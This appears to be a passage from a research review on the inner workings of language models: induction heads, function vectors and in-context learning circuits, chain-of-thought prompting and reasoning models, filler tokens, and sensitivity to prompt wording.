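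Literal copying would fail on the film reviews. The last word before the gap is "Sentiment:", which was followed by "positive" twice and "negative" once, so an induction head that matched only that word would favour "positive", the wrong answer. Olsson and colleagues propose that the heads in larger models also match text that is similar rather than identical. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can do a form of this soft matching, but not that trained models do it. Copying also depends on more than attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that, in a model with 70 million weights, removing the top induction head hurt copying less than removing the non-attention part of the same layer.

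### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for activations that represent the whole task. They used much the same method by which Lasnier and colleagues later found translation heads, inserting each head's average output from correct prompts into prompts whose example answers were shuffled. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect across tasks and added up their averages:

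function vector for a task = sum of the chosen heads' average outputs on correct prompts for that task

They added this vector to the activations about a third of the way through the model. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the largest Llama 2's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could already answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The vector for giving a word's opposite also worked in ordinary sentences that looked nothing like the original prompts.

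This is strong evidence that a compact signal specifies which task the model should perform. But it does not show how the heads derive the signal from the examples, or how later layers find the opposite of a particular word. Adding the vector in the late layers had far less effect, which suggests that much of the computation for the task happens after the signal appears.

### Which heads matter more

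Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They ranked every head twice, by how strongly it behaved as an induction head and as a function-vector head. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% of both rankings. But heads that ranked high on one tended to rank fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads could also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

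They therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy on ten-example prompts about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. The two teams had been using "in-context learning" to mean different things. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is based on the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models.

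Later work supports this result. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that reuses its layers. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed learning from examples more than removing induction heads did, though the other two models relied more on induction heads than the standard one.

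Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, so the simpler induction mechanism may help a model develop the more complex one. Yin and Steinhardt did not test this directly by retraining a model with induction heads suppressed.

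### From the examples to the answer

Neither mechanism amounts to a complete path from the examples to the answer. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced one in three open models with three to four billion weights. Their prompts had up to 12 short sentences in two classes, often with made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar", so that the label words gave no clue. In the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3, an open model family, the steps are roughly these:

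1. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, such as complaint or compliment, to the position of the label that follows. That position now holds a key (the class) and a value (the label).
2. At the end of the prompt, two heads do much of the work of computing the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety "reader" heads match that class against the stored keys and copy the labels that go with it.
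4. Later layers turn the result into scores, while about two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label.

Gao and Gao tested the steps by moving activations between prompts that differed in one respect. Swapping the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout affected the answer mainly through the values at the label positions, while replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class affected it mainly through the keys. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74, compared with a change of 0.02 for twenty random heads from the same layers. Removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.39 and left the model biased towards whichever label came last.

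The readers are in effect induction heads that match on class instead of identical tokens. Gao and Gao also liken the signal from the two heads in step 2 to a function vector, although it represents the class of one sentence and not a whole task. If this is right, it was partly wrong to ask which of the two mechanisms is responsible, at least for labelling sentences.

The circuit also has a gate. A head's weights must add up to one, so when a reader has nothing worth copying, its attention has to go somewhere, and most of it goes to the first token. Suppose *n* of the *N* labels in the prompt match the new sentence. Let *L* be a matching label's score, *S* the first token's score and *c* the contribution of all other positions, with non-matching labels scoring zero. The share of attention on the matching labels is then

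m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + c + e^S)

Attention heads in the early layers detect whether any label appears twice. If one does, a signal at the end of the prompt lowers *S*, and *m* rises. Artificially adding that signal to a prompt with no repeated labels made the readers shift attention from the first token to the labels.

This work also gives an internal account of the flipped-label results. Gao and Gao measured *R* and *P* at four sizes of Qwen3, using prompts whose labels were ordinary words:

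| Weights | R (examples) | P (word meaning) | Margin with ordinary labels | Margin with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | 2.18 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 3.30 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 5.40 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 6.74 | 1.05 |

Wei and colleagues called the ability to follow flipped labels emergent because only large models showed it. But even the smallest Qwen3 model has readers, brakes and a working gate. Both parts of the margin grow with size, but *R* grows faster. Accuracy can change sharply when *R* overtakes *P*, even if both grow gradually. Gao and Gao attribute some of the improvement with size to brake heads, which reduce the influence of word meaning and have a larger combined effect in larger models. This explanation is less secure because it rests on a correlation across four models, and they examined 640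 heads in each of the two larger models but only 288 in each of the smaller ones.

### What in the training produces the ability

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document tends to stay on one subject and in one style. A model that predicts text well has to infer such hidden properties from the words so far. Given a prompt full of examples, it could infer the task that they share in the same way:

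p(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of p(answer | prompt, task) × p(task | prompt)

On this account, the examples select a task the model already learned in training, which would also limit what a prompt can teach. The account fits the random-label result well, since the reviews and the format are strong evidence about the task even when the labels are useless. Xie and colleagues generated an artificial dataset with this hidden structure and trained small networks on it. The networks learned from examples in the prompt and reproduced some oddities of real models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples.

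However, real models depart from this ideal. When the order of the examples carries no information, Bayesian inference should satisfy a condition called the martingale property, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate it. Kossen and colleagues found that models give more weight to examples near the end of the prompt. The readers in the Qwen3 circuit also give more weight to recent labels, although the brakes cancel this bias. Reordering the examples left the average margin unchanged but shifted the margin by more than 1 on half of the prompts.

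In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of labelled handwritten characters and varied the properties of the data. The networks learned to use the labels in the sequence when the same characters came in bursts, when there were many rare characters, and when a character's label could change from one sequence to another. Natural language has similar properties. For example, a name may appear many times in one article and rarely elsewhere. With less bursty data and fewer classes, the networks tended to store the labels in their weights instead. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, did not learn in context even from the favourable data, so the data cannot be the only cause.

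Gao and Gao linked the gate in their circuit to one property of training data. They trained tiny models with 3.4 million weights on an artificial labelling task. When the examples were always reliable, the models solved the task but formed no gate. They then made the answer unpredictable whenever no label in the prompt had repeated. Four of five training runs learned this version, and all four formed a gate. Retraining on changed data tested how training produces this internal mechanism in the tiny models, but the result is only suggestive for Qwen3, whose training data they did not change.

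### What the circuit predicts, and where it stops

If step 1 is right, a model cannot use examples of a class that it does not already represent. Gao and Gao tried labelling words by whether some count was odd or even, or by their third letter. Simple linear tests did not detect these classes in the activations, and the models never learned them, no matter how many examples the prompt contained. When they inserted a class signal into the activations by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. Prompt writers can now check the activations for a class, and if it is missing, more examples are unlikely to help. The link between missing classes and failure is still only a correlation across a handful of tasks.

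Prompting results first led Gao and Gao to look for the gate. Qwen3 found the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two and 96% with six. But the outputs alone could not have shown that a single adjustable signal was responsible. This case does not fit well with Holtzman and Tan's remark that interpretability has largely confirmed existing hypotheses.

The attention formula, with constants fitted on 12-example prompts, was fairly accurate on prompts with one example per class but overestimated nearly every head on prompts with 18 examples. Gao and Gao also expected fine-tuning on longer prompts to strengthen the brakes, but it did not. They do not know what in training creates the brakes, or where about half of the gate's signal comes from. The circuit also relies on the model already being able to tell a complaint from a compliment, and most people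 would want that part of the film-review task explained.

Researchers have found these parts only in models with up to 8 billion weights, while the largest PaLM that Wei and colleagues tested had 540 billion. The circuit covers choices between two labels, not translation, free-form writing or following an instruction. Fine-tuning Qwen3 as a chat model left the circuit largely in place and multiplied both *R* and *P* by about 2.5, but this result comes from one model. Almost all the evidence about in-context learning in the much larger systems that most people use still comes from prompts.

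## Asking a model to think step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, is the clearest case of a prompting technique that developers later built into their models. In 2022, researchers had to ask for this reasoning. Many models now write it out unasked, so researchers can compare the prompt's original effect with what it still adds.

### The 2022 experiments

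In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jason Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) took ordinary prompts containing a few solved examples and rewrote the solutions to show the working. (Jerry Wei, who ran the flipped-label tests, is a different researcher.) In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The model then has to solve a new problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

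| Prompt | Solution shown for the tennis balls | Model's answer for the apples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 | 27 (wrong) |
| Chain of thought | 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11 | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9 (right) |

Eight worked examples raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The best earlier score was 55%, from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for the task and paired with a second model that checked its answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 15.6% to 46.9% on GSM8K but fell slightly, from 90.9% to 88.8%, on problems that need only one operation. Most models with fewer than 10 billion weights also did worse, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

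In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, published a few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let text-davinci-002 write its reasoning, then fed the reasoning back with a phrase that asked for the final answer. The model's GSM8K score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%, while eight examples with answers but no working had raised it only to 15.6%. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, the score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

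Kojima and colleagues also tried 16 different sentences on MultiArith. The nine that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7%. The seven that were misleading or irrelevant, such as "Don't think. Just feel." and "Abrakadabra!", scored between 9.3% and 18.8%, at best barely better than adding nothing. These results only partly support the premise that prompt findings depend on one wording. Every sentence that encouraged reasoning helped, but "Let's think" scored 21 points lower than "Let's think step by step."

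### Why written steps could help

Jason Wei and colleagues edited their prompts to test three simpler explanations of why the steps helped. To check whether the steps helped only by producing the right equation, they had the model write just the equation. This helped with problems of one or two steps, but hardly at all on GSM8K. To check whether the model merely needed more tokens in which to compute, they had it write a row of dots as long as the equation. To check whether the steps merely called up relevant knowledge, they put the steps after the answer in the examples. Neither of the last two prompts did better than a standard prompt.

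These are good prompt experiments because each explanation led to a prediction that could fail. They indicate that PaLM and LaMDA, another Google model, needed the steps to be meaningful and to come before the answer, but they do not explain why such steps work.

One explanation comes from the way a model computes. A model with *L* layers performs *L* updates, one after another, before it produces a token. If it answers at once, any chain of calculations in which each depends on the last has to fit into those *L* updates. If it first writes *t* tokens, the software feeds each of them back into the first layer, so that

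longest chain of dependent updates ≈ (t + 1) × L

For the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, writing 20 tokens raises the limit from 32 updates to 672.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal formalised this idea in theorems, including those in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarises the results. A Transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of components that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. If a widely believed conjecture is true, TC⁰ excludes tracking the order of a set of objects through a long series of shuffles and determining whether a path connects two points in a network. A Transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can solve problems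 outside TC⁰.

The theorems describe what happens as problems get longer and longer. The apple problem needs only one subtraction and one addition, far fewer operations than a large model has layers, so having too few layers probably doesn't explain why the model wrote 27. The theorems show that written steps must help with some problems, but GSM8K may not contain any of them.

A second explanation, which works for short problems too, comes from the training text. *Why think step by step?* (2023), by Ben Prystawski and colleagues, starts from the observation that text tends to mention closely related things together. Many documents say that Paris is the capital of France, and many describe the climate of Paris, but few describe the climate of "the capital of France". A model can get from one to the other through the city:

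p(oceanic climate | capital of France) = sum over cities of p(city | capital of France) × p(oceanic climate | city)

By writing "Paris" first, the model replaces one prediction that its training hardly covered with two that it covered well. The same could be true of the apple problem, since "23 − 20 = 3" and "3 + 6 = 9" are both far more common than the whole problem. Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea by training models on artificial data, and intermediate steps helped only when the data had this local structure. Training data therefore explains why the steps helped their small models. The explanation plausibly extends to PaLM and GPT-3, but nobody retrained those models on text with a different structure to test it.

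### Meaningless tokens

The dots in the 2022 experiment did not help, but the models had never learned to use them. Pfau and colleagues trained small models to do so. The task was to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits, added separately in each position, give sums that end in zero. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

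The models had four layers and 34 million weights. Half of their training sequences spelled out the sum of every pair of items before the answer, and the other half had dots in place of the sums. On lists of 12 items, the trained model was right 100% of the time when dots separated the question from the answer. A model trained to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, close to guessing, although it had made five times as many passes through the training data.

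Pfau and colleagues describe how dots could make this possible:

1. At each dot, one layer adds up a different pair of items.
2. The next layer looks for a third item that cancels the sum.
3. At the final position, the model checks whether any of the dots found one.

The model processes all the dots at the same time. Their content is fixed in advance, so no result from one dot goes back into the first layer at the next. Dots therefore let a model do more calculations in parallel, but the longest chain of dependent updates still has length *L*, so a model with any reasonable number of dots is still limited to TC⁰.

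It was also hard to train the models to use dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained them on dots without any written sums, the models did no better than ones without dots. The researchers also tried training them on written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning. In eight of nine runs, this did not teach the model to use dots.

This experiment refutes the claim that extra tokens can help only through their meaning. It also weakens the conclusion, drawn from the 2022 test with dots, that extra computation is useless without words, since that test showed only that PaLM and LaMDA could not use dots. The experiment refutes neither explanation of why written steps work, because dots cannot lengthen a chain of dependent calculations or supply a missing link such as "Paris". It also does not suggest that the gains of 2022 came from the number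 of tokens, since the small models needed a kind of demonstration that ordinary text seldom contains.

Pfau and colleagues noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens on common benchmarks, but this has changed with newer models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without special training. On a task called 2-fact addition, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's score from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a task about the positions of letters, filler raised DeepSeek's score from 61% to 70%. Filler helped only when it came after the question, which makes sense because a model cannot work on a question it has not yet read. These gains are much smaller than those from written steps in 2022, though the tasks are different. They are still large enough that a chain of thought may omit some of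 what the model computed while writing it, which matters for anyone who reads the steps as an explanation of the answer.

### From prompting to training

Training models on written solutions is older than chain-of-thought prompting. Jason Wei and colleagues credit the idea to Wang Ling and colleagues, whose 2017 paper describes training a model from scratch to solve mathematics problems through steps in ordinary language. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues collected a larger set of solutions and fine-tuned an existing model on them. This kind of training required people to write thousands of good solutions, while a chain-of-thought prompt needed only eight.

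Developers later returned to training, first fine-tuning models on many step-by-step solutions and then using reinforcement learning, which does not require people to write the steps. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) attributes the rise of "reasoning models" to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program scores the final answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests on code. When the answer is right, training also makes the reasoning before it more probable, so over many problems the model learns to write the kinds of reasoning that tend to end in a right answer. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write hypotheses, calculations, revisions and checks between special markers before they give an answer. These models do not need to be told to think step by step.

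This procedure can reward useful steps only if the model already writes them at least occasionally. The prompting experiments had shown that large models could write such steps, which made these models a promising starting point. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness* states that a reasoning model's capacity is still limited by that of the model it was trained from. If that is right, reinforcement learning mostly makes an existing ability reliable. The statement dates from January 2026, though, and may not hold for models trained since.

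### What the instruction adds now

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the GSM8K comparison on three open models from 2024. Mistral had tuned one of them, Mathstral, for mathematical reasoning. The other two are general-purpose models, although the developers of one, Qwen, had reported improvements in its reasoning.

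| Model | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best score with human-written worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Without the instruction or worked examples, Mathstral scored about twice as high as text-davinci-002 had with the instruction. Worked examples, the original form of the method, lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples distract a model like Mathstral by making it copy somebody else's style and format. Examples that Mathstral had written itself lowered its score far less, which supports this explanation. The instruction still raised Llama's score by 14 points, but it raised the other two models' scores by only about 2 points each. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

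The best-known study of the instruction's declining value is *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), by Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton business school. They compared one wording of the instruction with two other prompts, one that requested only the answer and one that contained only the question, and asked every question 25 times. According to the summary in Wharton's *Research and Insights*, models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models improved only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer.

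This is a good reason for users of reasoning models to leave the instruction out. Suppose, for illustration, that it raises accuracy from 60% to 62% but makes each answer take 50% longer. The time spent per correct answer then rises by about 45%, since 1.5 × 60 / 62 ≈ 1.45. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) proposes a similar but more general measure, which counts a prompt as valuable if it makes a result more probable or reduces the thinking needed to reach it. A prompt worth *b* bits reduces the typical amount of thinking needed to get the result by a factor of 2ᵇ.

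But a small gain from the instruction does not mean that written reasoning has become less valuable. The gain is a difference between two scores:

gain = accuracy with chain of thought − accuracy when answering directly

If a model writes out its reasoning even when the prompt requests only an answer, the direct-answer score already includes part of the benefit of reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that nothing prevented this in 16 of 20 published comparisons. They measured direct answers in two ways on 29 open models. In the "requested" version, the prompt asked for the final answer without working. In the "forced" version, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

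Asking models to answer without working often failed. On GSM8K, 43% of answers to such prompts were longer than 16 tokens, and a separate check found that 63% of these long answers contained a reasoning step. Even when the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", models gave long answers a third of the time. When the prompt did not mention working, nearly every answer was long.

The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its built-in reasoning switched off. On a set of competition mathematics problems, chain of thought improved its score by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. Most of the difference came from answers that were supposed to be direct. If long answers are about as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones about as accurate as forced ones, then

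gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − share of long answers) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max, 79% of the requested answers were long, which gives 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4, close to the 2.7 that they measured.

The same problem affects claims about which models benefit. In about one in five pairs of models, switching from requested to forced answers changed which model gained more. Kojima and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models gain more. On the competition problems, Ariel and colleagues confirmed this in seven of eight model series with requested answers, but in only four with forced ones. On a set of logic and language tasks, they confirmed it in six series with requested answers and all eight with forced ones. Wharton's conclusion that older or smaller models benefit most also relies on unconstrained answers.

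Kojima and colleagues' results are an early example of how a weak baseline can exaggerate a prompt's benefit. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the instruction raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% when they used one phrase to extract the final answer, but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% when they used another. They correctly counted this as no gain, but anyone who had tried only the first phrase would have reported an improvement of 42 points.

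Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply is an imperfect baseline, because it can change how the model answers in other ways. Written reasoning helped little on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, where the median gain was 0.7 points. But the most accurate model in the study still depended heavily on writing out its work on mathematics. Telling models to think step by step adds little because training already makes them do so.

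### Discovery, reliability and explanation

Holtzman and Tan consider chain of thought a success for prompting. They say that prompting led to its discovery, and that once it proved effective, researchers renamed it "inference-time compute", built it into OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and stopped calling it prompting. A less favorable reading is that the idea became dependable only through training, and that the explanation for it came from theory.

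The 2022 experiments showed that large models could already work through many kinds of problem in written steps, without further training. Prompting deserves much of the credit for this discovery, but the idea of writing out steps came from research on training. The result was surprising and took few resources to find, and it may well have been the most productive finding of its period. It is harder to say whether reasoning models would have arrived much later without it, because researchers were already fine-tuning models on written solutions.

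The sceptical reading is right that chain-of-thought prompting is unreliable. On a task about coin flips, LaMDA scored 50.0% with a standard prompt and between 71.4% and 99.6% with chain of thought, depending on which researcher had written the worked examples. On another task, reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers could not write examples that worked, while a third wrote some that worked perfectly. A model trained to reason this way doesn't need its user to write good examples. But training has not given users full control, since some models kept reasoning when instructed not to.

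This research is less convincing as an explanation of why step-by-step prompting works. The theorems establish what a model cannot do in a single pass, but they don't explain why the model got the apple problem wrong. The local structure of text is a better candidate explanation for short problems, supported by evidence from controlled training. Prompt experiments also contributed by showing that writing dots instead of reasoning, or reasoning after the answer, did not help the models of 2022. None of this work traces the computation inside a model, which Gao and Gao did for learning from examples.

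Researchers could test the training explanation directly by pretraining a large model on text without worked solutions and then asking it to think step by step. Kojima and colleagues could not rule out that such solutions mattered, because the developers of the models they tested had published too little about the training data. They argued that the models were unlikely to be simply memorising, since the same sentence helped several models on many tasks. This is reasonable evidence against memorised answers, but the models could still have learned to work in steps from the solutions in their training text.

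## Whether wording, tips and expert personas have reliable effects

Shortening "Let's think step by step" to "Let's think" lowered scores by 21 points in Kojima and colleagues' tests, and researchers have since found larger gaps between prompts that differ only in punctuation. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. If sensitivity is high, a published prompt effect may occur only with one wording, as critics of prompt research say, and popular advice such as offering the model a tip becomes hard to test.

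### Measurements from 2023 and 2024

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting: capital letters, spacing, the separators between parts of a prompt and the style of numbering for the options. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten plausible formats at random and calculated

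spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

The median spread in scores across prompt formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, on Llama 2 13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 in a wider search of 320 formats. Spreads stayed large with larger models, more examples in the prompt and instruction tuning. Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points with one format, the other led by at least two points with a different format about 14% of the time.

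Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions themselves. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the new versions and the team checked them by hand, which left roughly 200 valid wordings for a typical task. They ran 20 models on 39 tasks, for a total of about 6.5 million cases. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one instruction and ninth with another that meant the same. In the best-known example, replacing a comma with a colon in a question about rhymes raised text-davinci-002's score from 8% to 85%. The team chose that pair to show how large the differences can get, so it is not typical.

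They recommended reporting both the average and the best score over many wordings, because the two can differ widely. On the same rhyming task, two open models reached 74% with their best instruction but averaged 17% and 15%. A developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product can aim for the best score, while someone who types whatever comes to mind will get something closer to the average.

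### How much of the sensitivity came from scoring

Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match with the expected text on two of their three benchmarks. Both methods can mark a model wrong on a question it can answer correctly. For example, if a prompt leads a model to begin its reply with "The correct option is", the letters A, B, C and D are all very unlikely as the first token, and comparing their tiny probabilities may reveal little about which letter the model would have given.

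Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much the scoring method affects measured sensitivity to prompt wording, using seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions scored by comparing probabilities, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma wrote its answers freely and another model, the judge, checked them against the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Among the four open models, the average correlation between the model rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the scoring program could already recognise equivalent expressions, its results were about as stable as the judge's.

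This is strong evidence that the older spreads exaggerate how much rewording changes an ordinary user's results. The older measurements can still be right about the probabilities. The template did change which letter Gemma gave the highest probability, but this had little effect on the written answer.

Individual answers also changed even where the averages were stable. People graded answers to a sample of 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Across the six benchmarks, correctness was the same under every template for 73% of questions, but on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was only 52%. The software always took the most probable token, so the changes came from the wording rather than from random sampling.

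Using a model as judge adds a second prompt whose wording might matter, a problem that *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls a "prompt lottery". *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two judge prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both for 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for 7 of 10. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), the format of the judge's prompt shifted scores by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and judged model, but the size and direction of the effect varied between pairings. These results apply less strongly to Hua and colleagues, whose judge only had to compare an answer with the correct one. That leaves less room for opinion than choosing the better of two responses, and a second judge model gave almost identical scores.

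Other measurements from 2026 mostly show small changes in averages and larger ones in individual answers:

- **Averages.** *KairosAgent* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions for using tools changed a forecasting system's reasoning accuracy by at most 1.95 points, up in two domains and down in the third. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about what to deal with first in an emergency and found no statistically reliable shift in four models. Both teams were checking their own main results, and neither tried many wordings.
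- **Individual answers.** *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a model to label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Three rewordings of the instructions left 84% to 89% of the labels unchanged. On a finer scale, nearly all the labels stayed within one step of the original, so most of the changes were in borderline cases.
- **Differences between models.** *PSF-Med* (2026) tested nine models that answer questions about medical images. On the same benchmark, the share of answers that flipped after a rewording was 11 times as high in the worst model as in the best. Switching between asking whether something is present and whether it is absent caused the most flips, 25% to 35%.

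*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that frontier reasoning models were substantially more robust to rewording than expected from research on earlier models. That result covers only moral judgments by five models, but it is consistent with the smaller averages. A spread of 76 points is now a poor guide to how a strong model responds to small changes in punctuation.

### A bound on what rewording can do

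Why should two prompts with the same meaning produce different probabilities at all? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for an answer in the activations. Let **h₀** and **h₁** be a model's vectors for two wordings at some layer, and let *p* be the probability of a particular next token, such as the letter of the right answer. Over a short distance, a smooth function is close to a straight line, so

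log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here **g** is the gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast log *p* changes as each number in **h₀** changes. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so to the same approximation

|change in log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Rewording can therefore make little difference if the slopes are shallow, or if the model represents both wordings in nearly the same way.

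Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with up to four billion weights, using 12 templates. Wordings of one question moved further apart from layer to layer, although Liu and Chu had expected them to move closer together, as images of the same kind of object do in much of an image classifier. In Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between wordings grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 70 near the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to keep the bound low. Spelling mistakes usually pushed the vectors furthest apart, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases.

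The bound explains how a harmless change could have a large effect, but not why a particular change does. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and the two wordings are 5 units apart, so the bound is 2.5. If the difference between the wordings is (3, 4), log *p* changes by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, enough to make the token about 12 times as likely. If the difference is (4, −3), the change in log *p* is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The distance is the same in both cases, and only the direction differs. At a distance of 70, the straight-line approximation may also be poor, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that it introduces some error.

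They also tested what happened when, as the model processed one wording, they replaced its activation vector at a chosen layer with the vector from the other wording and let the remaining layers run. On the science questions, the log probability of the right answer in the 4-billion-weight Qwen1.5 had differed by 2.49 between wordings, on average. Replacing the vector a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73. The last of these reduced a typical 12-fold difference in probability to about twofold.

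Liu and Chu conclude that the distance between two prompts' activation vectors causes prompt sensitivity. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that wording affects the output through the difference between the vectors, which had to be true because a prompt can influence the output only through the activations. Replacing a vector later in the model also copies more of the other prompt's finished computation, so it would bring the outputs closer together even if distance were unimportant. A better test would move the vector by the same distance in many directions and check whether the gradient predicts the result. The measurements also don't show where prompt sensitivity comes from. Liu and Chu suggest that models learn each wording separately during training, but they did not train any language models to test this.

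### Stable prompts and stable models

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for the kinds of prompt that survive rewording. (They are not the Xie and Liang who proposed the Bayesian account of learning from examples.) They took 12,000 instructions, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one ten times, and so obtained 132,000 prompts. One model, Qwen-plus, answered them all, and another, Grok-4-fast, scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each group of 11 wordings, they calculated the average score and the standard deviation, and found that

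average score ≈ 93.6 − 1.08 × standard deviation

with the line accounting for 70% of the variation. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and conclude that prompts that perform better are also more robust.

Much of that relationship could be arithmetic. If ten answers score 90 and one scores 10, the average is about 83 and the standard deviation about 23, so a single failure lowers the average and raises the standard deviation. Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to vary. An easy instruction will get good answers however someone phrases it, so its consistent scores reflect the task more than the wording. Some of the rewrites also changed more than the wording, by adding unrelated history or fiction or by deliberately making the request vaguer.

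The second half of the study is more useful because it changed the prompts deliberately. Stable, high-scoring prompts more often contained technical terms and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". Xie and colleagues built a program that adds such terms and directions to a request, and variation in code-writing scores fell by 40.7% with no loss in the average. The program works partly by making the request more specific, which leaves the model less to guess. The study used one answering model and one judge, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

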